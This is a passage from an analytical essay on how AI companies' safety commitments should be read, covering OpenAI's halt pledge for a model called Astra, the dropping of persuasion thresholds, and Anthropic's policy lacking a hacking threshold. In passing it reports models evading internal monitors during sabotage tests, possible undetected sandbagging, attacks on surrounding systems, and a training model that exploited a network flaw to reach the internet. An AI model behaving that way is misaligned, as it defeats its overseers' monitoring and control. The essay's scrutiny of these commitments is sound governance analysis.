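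The two-week pause is limited evidence that OpenAI kept its pledge. OpenAI began the pause in response to the Hugging Face breach, which it had disclosed on 21 July, and did not give the pause's dates in its announcements. The pause may have been nearly or completely over when OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. A pause that began for another reason could still satisfy the pledge, but only if it covered the period when the pledge applied.

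### Does "cannot rule out" count?

If the halt applied from 7 August, OpenAI has to show either that what it did over the next three weeks counted as a halt or that it had already specified the standards for ending one. The company has a much easier case if the halt applied only from 1 September.

The framework defines Critical by what a model "can" do. Taken literally, this means Astra reached the threshold as soon as it had the ability, even if OpenAI didn't know. But a company can't act on a capability it hasn't discovered, so a reader has to ask how much evidence is enough. The framework sets out different responses for different stages. If a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards without waiting for a formal determination. If a model is "forecasted to reach" Critical, it needs additional safeguards during development. The table requires a halt only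 when a model has reached Critical.

OpenAI's best defence is that "cannot rule out" is a weaker conclusion than "likely", and much weaker than "has reached". On this reading, OpenAI's commitments required at most extra safeguards for Astra in August, which it was applying, and no halt until September.

OpenAI's past practice supports the opposite view. The company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. Its August announcement about Astra recalled its preparations for High biological capability in 2025 and said it was "applying the same principle here". A company's practice is poor evidence of what its promise means when the practice serves its own interests, but this practice burdened OpenAI, so outsiders had good reason to rely on it. It would also be strange to demand more certainty at the level where a mistake would do more harm. OpenAI could reply that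 a halt is a far greater burden than safeguards before a release, and so should require better evidence. That would be a sensible rule for a policy, but the framework uses the same procedure to determine both levels.

Readers also treated the two conclusions as nearly the same. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but the company had written only that Astra "may" meet the threshold.

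Tying the halt to a formal determination also lets the company choose when the halt starts. If it wrote its standards first and made the determination afterwards, the halt could last less than a day. OpenAI restarted its large run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. This isn't necessarily suspicious, because a company should write its standards before it needs them, and a well-prepared company might never have to halt. OpenAI also needed some time for testing. Astra spent 29 hours developing an attack on a widely used browser, and needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official version after OpenAI's experts found that their copy lacked some of the usual protections.

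When OpenAI did decide, it counted Astra as crossing the threshold, though the vague wording gave it several ways to avoid doing so. Its own experts had seen Astra defeat a browser and an operating system, which is arguably not "many" systems. The system card also reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although Astra found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold omitted "all severity levels" and changed "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". If this looser reading is right for Astra, OpenAI should also apply it to the unnamed model from July, for which "all severity levels" was supposed to be an obstacle to crossing the threshold.

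### Specified, or met?

Specifying a standard means stating it, which a company can do long before it meets the standard. If a school must close until it has specified standards for fire safety, it may reopen once it has written them down, even if it hasn't installed the sprinklers. That would be a foolish safety rule on its own, so a reader who cares about purpose would want to interpret "specified" as "met".

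That interpretation is unnecessary, because the framework also requires a model at Critical to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. During a halt, OpenAI may not continue development even in a perfectly secure environment. Specifying the standards ends the halt, but OpenAI may then do only work that has adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's policy in August closely resembles the second duty. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements. For the work it covered, this policy is stricter than a duty to halt only until standards are "specified". But OpenAI was allowed to pause just some of the work if the halt had not yet begun, or if it had already specified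 Critical standards.

The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI had specified the standards by August. On 7 August its security requirements were already definite enough to separate permitted activities from paused ones. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements in the weeks after the breach, and defining a requirement is much the same as specifying it. But in September it said it had held back larger runs for future versions of Astra "while we established higher bars" for the safety and security of their training environment. This suggests that part of the specification was unfinished in August, while smaller runs went ahead. OpenAI could answer that it had finished the standards for small runs and needed stricter ones for large runs. That would be reasonable engineering, since a large run may produce a much more capable model, but the pledge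 doesn't provide for halting only large runs.

Outsiders also can't judge whether the new requirements "would meet a Critical standard", because the framework doesn't describe that standard. Its appendix gives example safeguards and security practices only for High models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 AI Lab Watch review, complained that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The complaint applies most strongly at Critical, where OpenAI decides both what the standard is and whether it has specified it.

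Some of the test results were encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test OpenAI based on the July breach, models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI thought it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming in tests. The company has not published a pass mark, so nobody outside it can say whether these results are good enough.

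A later incident showed why it matters whether a company has met its requirements or only written them. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 20 September a research model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

### Is a partial pause a halt?

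That September stop sounds like a halt. The August measures are harder to describe as one, because OpenAI itself wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" the framework. But the cybersecurity row requires a halt, and the only question is what the company has to halt.

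"Further development" must at least include training Astra to be more capable. It should also include training new versions of Astra, since halting work on a dangerous model would be pointless if OpenAI could still build a stronger successor. But it shouldn't include all work on the model. If the pledge forbade testing, OpenAI couldn't find out which safeguards would work, and might never learn enough to specify its standards and end the halt. Training a model to refuse criminals' requests also changes the model, but few people would want a safety pledge to prevent that.

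On this reading, OpenAI could continue safety work but not work that made Astra more capable. The company came fairly close to this. It prioritised safety and alignment work in the move to more secure environments. It said the smaller training runs were meant to assess the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before going further. If that is true of every run, OpenAI has a good argument that it halted development in this sense. But if some runs simply made Astra better at coding, they were further development. Some probably did, since OpenAI was preparing Astra for sale at the time.

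The purpose of the pledge doesn't settle what must stop. Alongside the threshold, OpenAI warns of attacks on military systems, industrial systems and its own infrastructure. A training run in a sealed and closely monitored environment adds little to those dangers now. But it may soon produce a model that is harder to contain, and OpenAI may have wanted a halt to give itself time to improve its safeguards.

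OpenAI published its intended meaning in February, but this time people who would defer to the author's interpretation have none to defer to. In its three announcements about Astra between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI repeatedly mentions the framework but doesn't mention the instruction to halt or explain how a partial pause satisfied it.

Public reaction was fairly favourable. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. She argued that pacing development means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and added that market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment internally would determine how long such efforts lasted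 and how robust they were.

Toner is probably right about how a careful company should behave, and OpenAI did show caution by delaying Astra some weeks and accepting monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. But she is defending a promise to go as slowly as safety requires, whereas OpenAI had promised to stop. Freedman's worry about market pressure is a reason to prefer the promise to stop, because a company under pressure can more easily persuade itself that it has slowed down enough than that it has stopped.

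OpenAI therefore seems to have complied if the requirement to halt applied only after the September determination and OpenAI had finished its standards by then. If "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger the requirement, OpenAI probably did not comply for part of August, unless it had finished the standards by 7 August or limited the remaining training to safety work.

### The update that was supposed to come first

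OpenAI had planned to avoid this uncertainty. In April 2025 it wrote that it had no models at Critical and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reached that level. This statement is weaker than a promise, but it helps explain why the Critical entries contain so little detail, which OpenAI was leaving for a later version.

OpenAI had not published the later version when Astra arrived. On 18 August it announced that it would revise the framework because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that it had once only imagined. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical two weeks later, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. In November it described new procedures, including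 safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. These may end up in the new framework, but describing current practice doesn't commit the company to continuing it.

People who think that unforeseen capabilities call for a new agreement have an unusually good case here. OpenAI had concluded that its text needed more work before it could govern a model like Astra, so it could have published the new standards before restarting the large run. The halt was also a better interim rule than the one in the ABM Treaty's Statement D, which left both countries arguing about what they could do before they agreed on limits. Under OpenAI's pledge, development stops until the standards are finished, so the company has a reason to finish them quickly. But OpenAI also decides when they are finished, and it doesn't have to show them to anyone.

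### Records that would settle it

The most useful record would be a dated copy of the standards OpenAI adopted for Critical models. If the standards were complete by 7 August, the company had nothing left to specify and could continue any work that met them. If they were complete only in late August, outsiders would need a list of the Astra training runs between those dates, with each run's purpose and safeguards. For the July breach, the important records are any assessment of the unnamed model's capabilities and the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion about it.

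As in the February dispute, OpenAI should already have many of these records, and it could probably publish dates and short descriptions without helping attackers. But the framework doesn't require the company to announce when a halt begins or ends. The Astra system card gives only a summary of the internal report on safeguards, and that report is mainly relevant to the decision to release the model.

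Outsiders may learn more from OpenAI's agreement to give four organisations access to its internal systems, reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the four, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR's findings should help show whether OpenAI meets its standards now, but they may not reveal what the company had specified in August.

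The other is California's lawsuit, which Bonta filed on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive and that its conduct is a public nuisance, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the breach. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. A court could order the company to produce more. But the claims rely on public nuisance and unfair competition law, so a judge could decide them without ruling on what "halt further development" means.

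## Does silence exclude? Capabilities and kinds of system that a commitment does not name

Larkfield's model can con bank clerks into transferring money, but Larkfield's pledge mentions only hacking. Real policies have similar omissions. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for persuasion, and Anthropic's policy has none for hacking. Knowing how a company decided which dangers to name helps readers work out what an omission means.

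### How companies choose what to name

OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only for its Tracked Categories. A capability qualifies for tracking if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning OpenAI can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm. It must be measurable, with tests of abilities that "closely track" the potential for that harm. It must be severe, as the framework defines the term. It must be net new, in that nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning people would feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

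A danger can be real, new and easy to test for and still not qualify under these criteria. Larkfield's con artist is probably an example. Smooth talking can obviously lead to theft, and Larkfield could measure the ability by having the model phone clerks who had agreed to take part. Fraud by thousands of tireless callers at once is also arguably new. But the model would probably fail on severity, because the thefts would have to add up to hundreds of billions of dollars. It might also fail the last criterion, since banks can sometimes reverse a transfer.

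Four of OpenAI's five criteria concern the danger itself, while the measurability criterion depends on what OpenAI can test. OpenAI has a good reason for requiring measurability. A threshold without a test leads to arguments like the one over whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and a company can win those arguments simply by being the only one with any data. But a capability could be as dangerous as anything in the framework and fail this criterion only because nobody has worked out how to test for it, which is most likely when people understand the danger least.

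Anthropic selects dangers differently. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, focuses on a small number of especially salient catastrophic risks. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for dangers on the scale of threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The report calls the threat from novel biological weapons "inherently uncertain" and covers it anyway. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 2 April 2026, had four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one for automated research. Anthropic conceded that it couldn't yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed them.

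OpenAI can leave out a danger because it is hard to measure, and Anthropic can leave one out because it isn't catastrophic enough. This difference probably explains why OpenAI has a threshold for hacking and Anthropic doesn't.

### Research Categories

OpenAI has a middle status, called Research Categories, for dangers that don't meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Some need more study before OpenAI can measure them rigorously. Others may not cause harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers.

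The framework lists five: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (when a model deliberately does worse in tests than it could), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to further work out how each could cause harm, work on tests, and publish summaries of its findings "where feasible". The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend changes to OpenAI's practices or to the framework.

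These are duties to study, and none requires OpenAI to hold back a model. The framework also gives a "potential response" for each category, some of which would be demanding. If a model is High or Critical in a tracked area and can also undermine safeguards, OpenAI's case for its safeguards must hold up despite that ability. If a model sandbags, OpenAI must find a way to draw out its full ability or assume a cautious upper bound. But for autonomous replication, where a model can copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, the only potential response is to make this a Tracked Category. OpenAI doesn't specify what evidence would lead it to do so.

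Suppose OpenAI built a model that could copy itself onto other companies' computers but did not reach the High threshold in any tracked area. OpenAI would have to study this ability, but no threshold in the framework would stop it from releasing the model. It would still be unreasonable to infer from the missing threshold that OpenAI thought the model was safe, because OpenAI had published its concern about the ability. The 2025 framework listed persuasion neither as a tracked area nor as one to study, so its omission is harder to interpret.

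### Persuasion leaves the framework

In 2023, OpenAI sorted persuasion risk into four levels. A Medium model could write something as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, or argue as well as a randomly chosen person. OpenAI thought such a model would help with typical scams. A High model would match a "country-wide change agent", presumably someone who can shift a nation's politics. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. If safeguards could not bring a model's risk down to Medium, OpenAI could not release it.

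The category also included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information), so Larkfield's con artist would have belonged there. In the 2025 framework, social engineering appears only in the definition of long-range autonomy, and deception appears only in the category on undermining safeguards.

OpenAI also said in 2023 that it had chosen its list to be the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably imagine. On that theory, the list could still cover a danger it didn't name, because a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe would set off one of the listed tripwires first. The 2025 criteria don't provide the same assurance, because OpenAI applies them to each capability separately.

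OpenAI's main reason for dropping persuasion was that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. That is easier to accept for the High level than for the Critical one, since swinging an election might do enormous damage without killing anyone or costing a measurable sum. But in 2023 OpenAI had described Critical persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", and it is hard to see how such a weapon could fall outside the definition. OpenAI keeps Critical thresholds for other abilities long before models reach them, so it could not easily defend the decision by saying that no model is close to that level of persuasion.

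OpenAI's other reason was that many problems with persuasion need solutions across society. It mentioned its support for technical standards and state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may be useful, but they do not replace a test that can block a release.

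Fortune collected reactions the next day. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that fights manipulated media, called the change a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to particular groups, such as children or people living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI's definition of severity does not address that objection, because it counts total harm regardless of who suffers it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks less priority just as their models came close to posing them.

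An AI safety researcher at another organisation, who defended OpenAI anonymously, thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle persuasion, which is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than helping someone build a weapon. Persuasion can also do good. Fortune cites research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

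That research also suggests that experimenters can measure persuasion to some extent, although a test before release might not predict how people will use a model afterwards. A more relevant experiment would measure whether a model can get people to act against their own interests, as in OpenAI's old description of Critical. Even a clear result would not refute OpenAI's stated reason, because changing people's minds is not in itself severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Someone who wants persuasion back in the framework would have to show how changing people's minds leads to severe harm, or argue that OpenAI's definition of harm is too narrow.

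In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. OpenAI has since included a related risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A danger's absence from one company's list is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small, and stronger evidence about how that company drew up its list.

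### Claude Mythos Preview and a policy without a hacking threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic did not release it to the public. It gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

The system card includes a chapter on hacking. Anthropic reported that the model solved all 35 challenges it attempted from Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, in all ten trials. External testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had done this. The model failed in a simulated industrial network and found no new exploits in a properly configured sandbox.

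None of the four thresholds then in force covered the danger that criminals might use these skills. The threshold for automated research mentions "weapons development", which someone might take to include exploits, but it concerns AI that replaces or greatly accelerates large teams of top researchers. Anthropic had also limited its evaluations for this threshold to AI research. The sabotage threshold applied to Mythos Preview, and a model that hacks well is better able to commit sabotage. But for that threshold, Anthropic promised to assess and report on the risk that its own models might act against the organisations using them, not to keep a model away from hackers.

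Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It presented the limits, which went beyond the policy, as a response to what it had found in testing. In version 3.1 of the policy, it had left room for such a decision by writing that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer, even in situations that its commitments didn't cover.

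Readers disagreed about what the footnote implied. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier, what do I think*, a LessWrong post, argues that the policy had failed to restrain the release. A commenter thought this too pessimistic and suggested that Anthropic meant only that the danger was a specific one, rather than an excessively powerful general intelligence. Both could be right, since the policy did not restrain the release, but whether that was a failure depends on whether the policy should have covered hacking.

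OpenAI's framework would have treated the same model differently. It rates a model High in cybersecurity if the model automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice, and Mythos Preview very probably did so. OpenAI would then have needed safeguards against misuse before releasing it. One safeguard OpenAI suggests is giving access only to trusted users, which is roughly what Anthropic did. The outcome might have been similar, but OpenAI would have been bound by a public commitment, whereas Anthropic restricted access voluntarily.

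The omission was probably deliberate. Anthropic's May 2025 policy listed cyber operations among the capabilities it would investigate without yet setting a threshold, and Anthropic had said it might use tiered access or phased releases for models with advanced hacking skills. The list had been removed by version 3.1. Anthropic does name the danger in its documents for lawmakers and regulators. The California compliance framework it announced in 2025 covers "cyber offense", and its legislative proposal (Anthropic, 2026) lists offensive cyber operations among four risks that developers should be legally required to test for. The company evidently thinks AI hacking can be catastrophic in the sense a law would use, though perhaps not in the stronger sense it reserves for its own policy.

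In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August report, Mowshowitz (2026) found it "odd, even now" to exclude hacking. He understood the argument that hacking isn't catastrophic enough by itself, but thought Anthropic had to deal with it in practice. Anthropic has dealt with hacking outside the policy. When it later released Claude Fable 5 for general use, it added safeguards that block high-risk cybersecurity work, and it reserved Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, for trusted partners.

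Elsewhere in the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used its policy's purpose to narrow a danger the policy did name. One threshold covered systems that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make new biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, because they made such teams more productive in general. It rejected that reading because it didn't match the risks the policy was about, and said it would probably revise the text. The revised threshold, in force by July, covers models that can stand in for a world-leading specialist.

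The narrower reading is sensible, since a good search engine also makes people more productive. But someone who reads by purpose could have used the same method to argue that the policy covers hacking, because its stated aim is to manage catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Anthropic kept control of the result in both cases, since it interpreted the existing threshold itself and used its discretion where there was no threshold.

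### Which systems count?

A policy may name a capability but leave unclear whether it covers the kind of system that has it. OpenAI's scope clause covers deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold and gives four examples.

The first is every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. "Frontier" is imprecise, so a company can leave a model out by saying it isn't one. Fortune reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. This may have been consistent with the framework, if GPT-4.1 had no plausible chance of reaching a threshold. But outsiders had little evidence to check this, because that evidence would have been in the missing report.

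OpenAI's second example is any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents the company uses only internally. An internal model that isn't an agent doesn't fit this description, but it could still fall under the general rule about deployments, because the four items are only examples.

Under version 3.1, a Risk Report must cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of models already covered. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a discussion of such a model within 30 days of making the determination, rather than within 30 days of its staff starting to use the model. Only the risks behind the four thresholds count, so a new internal model whose only danger was its usefulness to hackers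 would need no discussion unless its hacking ability also made sabotage more likely.

The rule has led to a disclosure. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic intends to use Model 2 only internally. Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. If the policy had covered only released models, outsiders might never have learned that Model 2 existed.

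Anthropic has also taken precautions that its policy doesn't mention. Before making an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to staff in February, it set aside 24 hours to check whether the model might damage the company's internal systems, a step it had never taken before.

OpenAI's third example is a significant change to the conditions under which people use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or publishing its weights. The fourth is an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability.

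The fourth example is hard to apply because OpenAI can't know that an increase is unexpectedly large until someone has looked for it. A footnote adds that if a model has not crossed a High threshold, versions distilled or fine-tuned from it will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe capability has risen significantly. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI can fairly say that repeating every test on a smaller copy of a harmless model would be wasteful. But a short test for unexpected increases would take much less work, and without one the fourth example applies only if somebody happens to notice such an increase.

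Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and labelled it experimental. Within days, anyone could use it free in the Gemini app, but Google had not published a model card, its equivalent of a system card. A Google product director told TechCrunch that experimental releases were a limited way to gather feedback. She said the company had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short model card in mid-April, and critics complained that it contained little about safety tests. That August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit.

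The Seoul signatories promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and to be open about how they carried out their commitments. The text has no exception for experimental models. In ordinary language, a company has deployed a model once the public can use it, whatever the label, so the critics were right on this point. But Google said it had done the tests, and the text has no deadline for publishing anything.

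Google's best defence is therefore that the Seoul text sets no deadline, not that the model was called "experimental". If a contract set no deadline, American courts would require performance within a reasonable time. A safety report is most useful before people start to rely on the model, so publishing one several weeks after a free public release seems late. But that is a judgment about what the signatories ought to have done, and the Seoul text doesn't clearly require earlier publication.

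**Teams of agents.** OpenAI's framework seems to cover a group of models that are dangerous only together, even though its thresholds for hacking describe what a "model" can do. OpenAI explains elsewhere in the framework that thresholds describe what "an AI system" might do, and it imposes the resulting duties on "covered systems". It also promises to test models with the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and organises its work), so if the best scaffold is a team of copies, OpenAI should test the team. The case for including a team of different models is weaker, but "system" is a natural word for such a team.

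Anthropic's thresholds fit teams better. They refer to "AI systems" in the plural, and one part of the research threshold is whether Anthropic's "models" could replace its entire research staff. The timing rules fit teams less well. Between Risk Reports, version 3.1 requires a new discussion of risk when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model has come into scope. If Anthropic instead discovered a much better way to organise a thousand copies of an old model, it might not have to discuss the risk until the next report, up to six months later. OpenAI's third example would probably cover such an arrangement if OpenAI offered it to customers, because it would be a significant new feature.

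### Does naming some dangers permit the rest?

OpenAI's framework is open-ended about systems but much less so about capabilities. A new kind of system can fall under the general rule even if it resembles none of the four examples. But the rule applies only to systems that might reach a threshold, and only the three tracked areas have thresholds, so no change in the kind of system could bring persuasion back under the framework.

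The canon that listing some things implies excluding others has some force here. It applies more strongly to persuasion, which OpenAI removed and gave reasons for removing, than to a danger nobody has thought of. But while a lease that lists permitted pets forbids dogs by omitting them, a safety pledge lists a company's duties, so omitting a capability doesn't forbid releasing a model that has it. Omitting persuasion therefore means only that OpenAI has promised no particular precaution at a particular level of persuasive ability, not that it has declared persuasive models safe or that releasing one would be responsible.

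OpenAI and Anthropic both say they care about risks that their frameworks don't cover. OpenAI notes that its safety work addresses many harms below its framework's definition of severe, and Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important". Having said this to show how careful they are, they can't consistently answer a complaint about a dangerous model by pointing out that the danger wasn't on the list.

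A general promise therefore still applies alongside the specific ones. OpenAI declares itself "committed to safely developing and deploying highly capable AI systems", and nothing in its thresholds contradicts that. But it is hard to tell what the general promise requires. If Larkfield had promised to develop AI safely and then released the con artist without precautions, after its own tests had shown how well the model stole money, it would have broken that promise. If it had warned the banks and limited each customer to ten calls a day, reasonable people could disagree about whether it had kept the promise. Companies began to write conditional commitments partly because general promises are hard to check.

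OpenAI's criteria give readers something more definite to apply to a new danger. OpenAI says it treats a capability as a Tracked Category "if the capability creates a risk that meets five criteria", and that it updates the list periodically or when it learns something significant. If a new capability clearly met all five, its absence from the list would look like a delay rather than a decision to exclude it. Critics could fairly demand that OpenAI add it or explain why not. But they couldn't claim that a model had crossed a threshold, because OpenAI would not have written one for that capability.

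Mythos Preview shows that a company can act cautiously without a threshold. Mowshowitz takes companies' safety policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects that a leading company would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it was obviously dangerous in the relevant way, and would find some way to ignore a crossing that seemed harmless. He would still prefer companies to honour their thresholds in the latter case, because commitments exist for times when people are tempted to make exceptions.

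The con artist case shows that when a company relies on good judgment alone, outsiders have no commitment to check its decisions against. Anthropic had not published any condition it had to meet before releasing Mythos Preview to everyone. If it had released the model in April without safeguards against hackers, critics could have called the decision reckless, but they could not have shown that it broke a commitment in the policy.

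Mowshowitz also worries that picking out a few threats may lead a company to neglect the others. If so, naming some dangers would make the rest worse, even though a commitment's silence about them permits nothing. Outsiders could partly check this by looking at what companies do about dangers they have left out. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had external groups test hacking and harmful manipulation, neither of which had a threshold in its policy, and this counts against the worry. If OpenAI has kept running its old persuasion tests before each release, and has sometimes changed a release because of them, its general promise has some practical effect. If it stopped when it dropped the category, as Fortune reported it would, the list has in practice limited what OpenAI checks before release.

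Drafting records could help show whether a company considered a danger and why it left it out. OpenAI published its reasons for leaving out persuasion, so readers can dispute them. For hacking, the most useful record would be Anthropic's discussion of why it removed cyber operations from its policy between May 2025 and April 2026. If Anthropic decided that other safeguards were enough, it could name them and say when it would reconsider. If it wanted a shorter policy, the omission is almost no evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thought a hacking model would be.

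## How drafters can make scope explicit

Diplomats who negotiate arms treaties have the same problem as AI companies when they want to ban weapons that nobody has invented yet. In Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which names no specific germs, states promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A year after the treaty opened for signature, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to splice new genes into bacteria. Article I didn't need to be amended, because it already covered engineered germs with no peaceful use.

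The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 works the same way, and diplomats call its method the general purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if the chemical's type and quantity fit the purpose. The treaty also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, but these mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check.

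Soviet chemists secretly developed a family of nerve agents called Novichoks, which were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. When someone used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018, the treaty already banned it as a weapon, because murder isn't a permitted purpose. The treaty's members added Novichoks to the schedules in November 2019, and the change took effect the following June. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that wasn't on the updated schedules but was still banned.

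AI companies usually use a single list to define both the dangers their duties cover and the tests they run, as OpenAI does with its three Tracked Categories. A company could instead define the dangers broadly and keep a shorter list of the abilities it always tests for.

Defining weapons by purpose makes breaches hard to detect. The same vat can grow anthrax for a vaccine or for a bomb. The 1972 germ weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it. States also argue about what the permitted purposes cover. The chemical weapons treaty allows the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. The treaty's members did not decide until 2021, by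 a vote, that spraying such drugs into the air doesn't count as law enforcement.

Intention would be a poor test for AI, since Larkfield never intends its models to rob anyone. It would do better to define the danger by what a model could cause, and borrow the rule that type and quantity must fit the stated purpose:

> This pledge covers any model that could help someone get into computer systems without permission, by any method. We may supply such a model for defence, but only to people who defend systems, and only with the abilities they need.

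Larkfield could still lend its hacking model to a hospital's security staff, but it couldn't sell it to anyone who ticked a box marked "defence".

### A purpose clause that works in one direction

A company that states its purpose also has to settle what happens when the purpose and the wording conflict. Otherwise it can use the purpose to excuse itself from a duty, as Larkfield might if it called one loan after another harmless. One solution is to let the purpose add duties but never remove them:

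> We made this pledge to stop our models from causing serious break-ins, whoever runs them. Where the wording is unclear, the reading that serves that purpose applies. Neither the purpose nor the reasons we give for a duty excuse us from a duty the wording imposes.

The last sentence would have prevented most of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about whether OpenAI's reason for a safeguard also limited it. The sentence would also block some sensible exceptions. If the wording plainly forbids a harmless loan, Larkfield has to turn the hospital away or amend the pledge. That seems acceptable, because Larkfield can write in the exceptions it expects to need, where everyone can read them.

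This clause doesn't help when the wording clearly leaves something out. "Release" still wouldn't cover the thousands of copies inside Larkfield's own network, so Larkfield has to change that word.

### Lists and what they leave out

The simplest technique is to mark a list as a set of examples. Larkfield could promise to prevent "break-ins of every kind, for example through software flaws or stolen passwords", and nobody could then argue that it meant only those two. The general phrase is safer at the start, because judges often assume that one at the end of a list covers only things that resemble the items before it, a rule lawyers call *ejusdem generis*. "Software flaws, stolen passwords and other methods" might therefore not cover a break-in by a model that bribes a guard.

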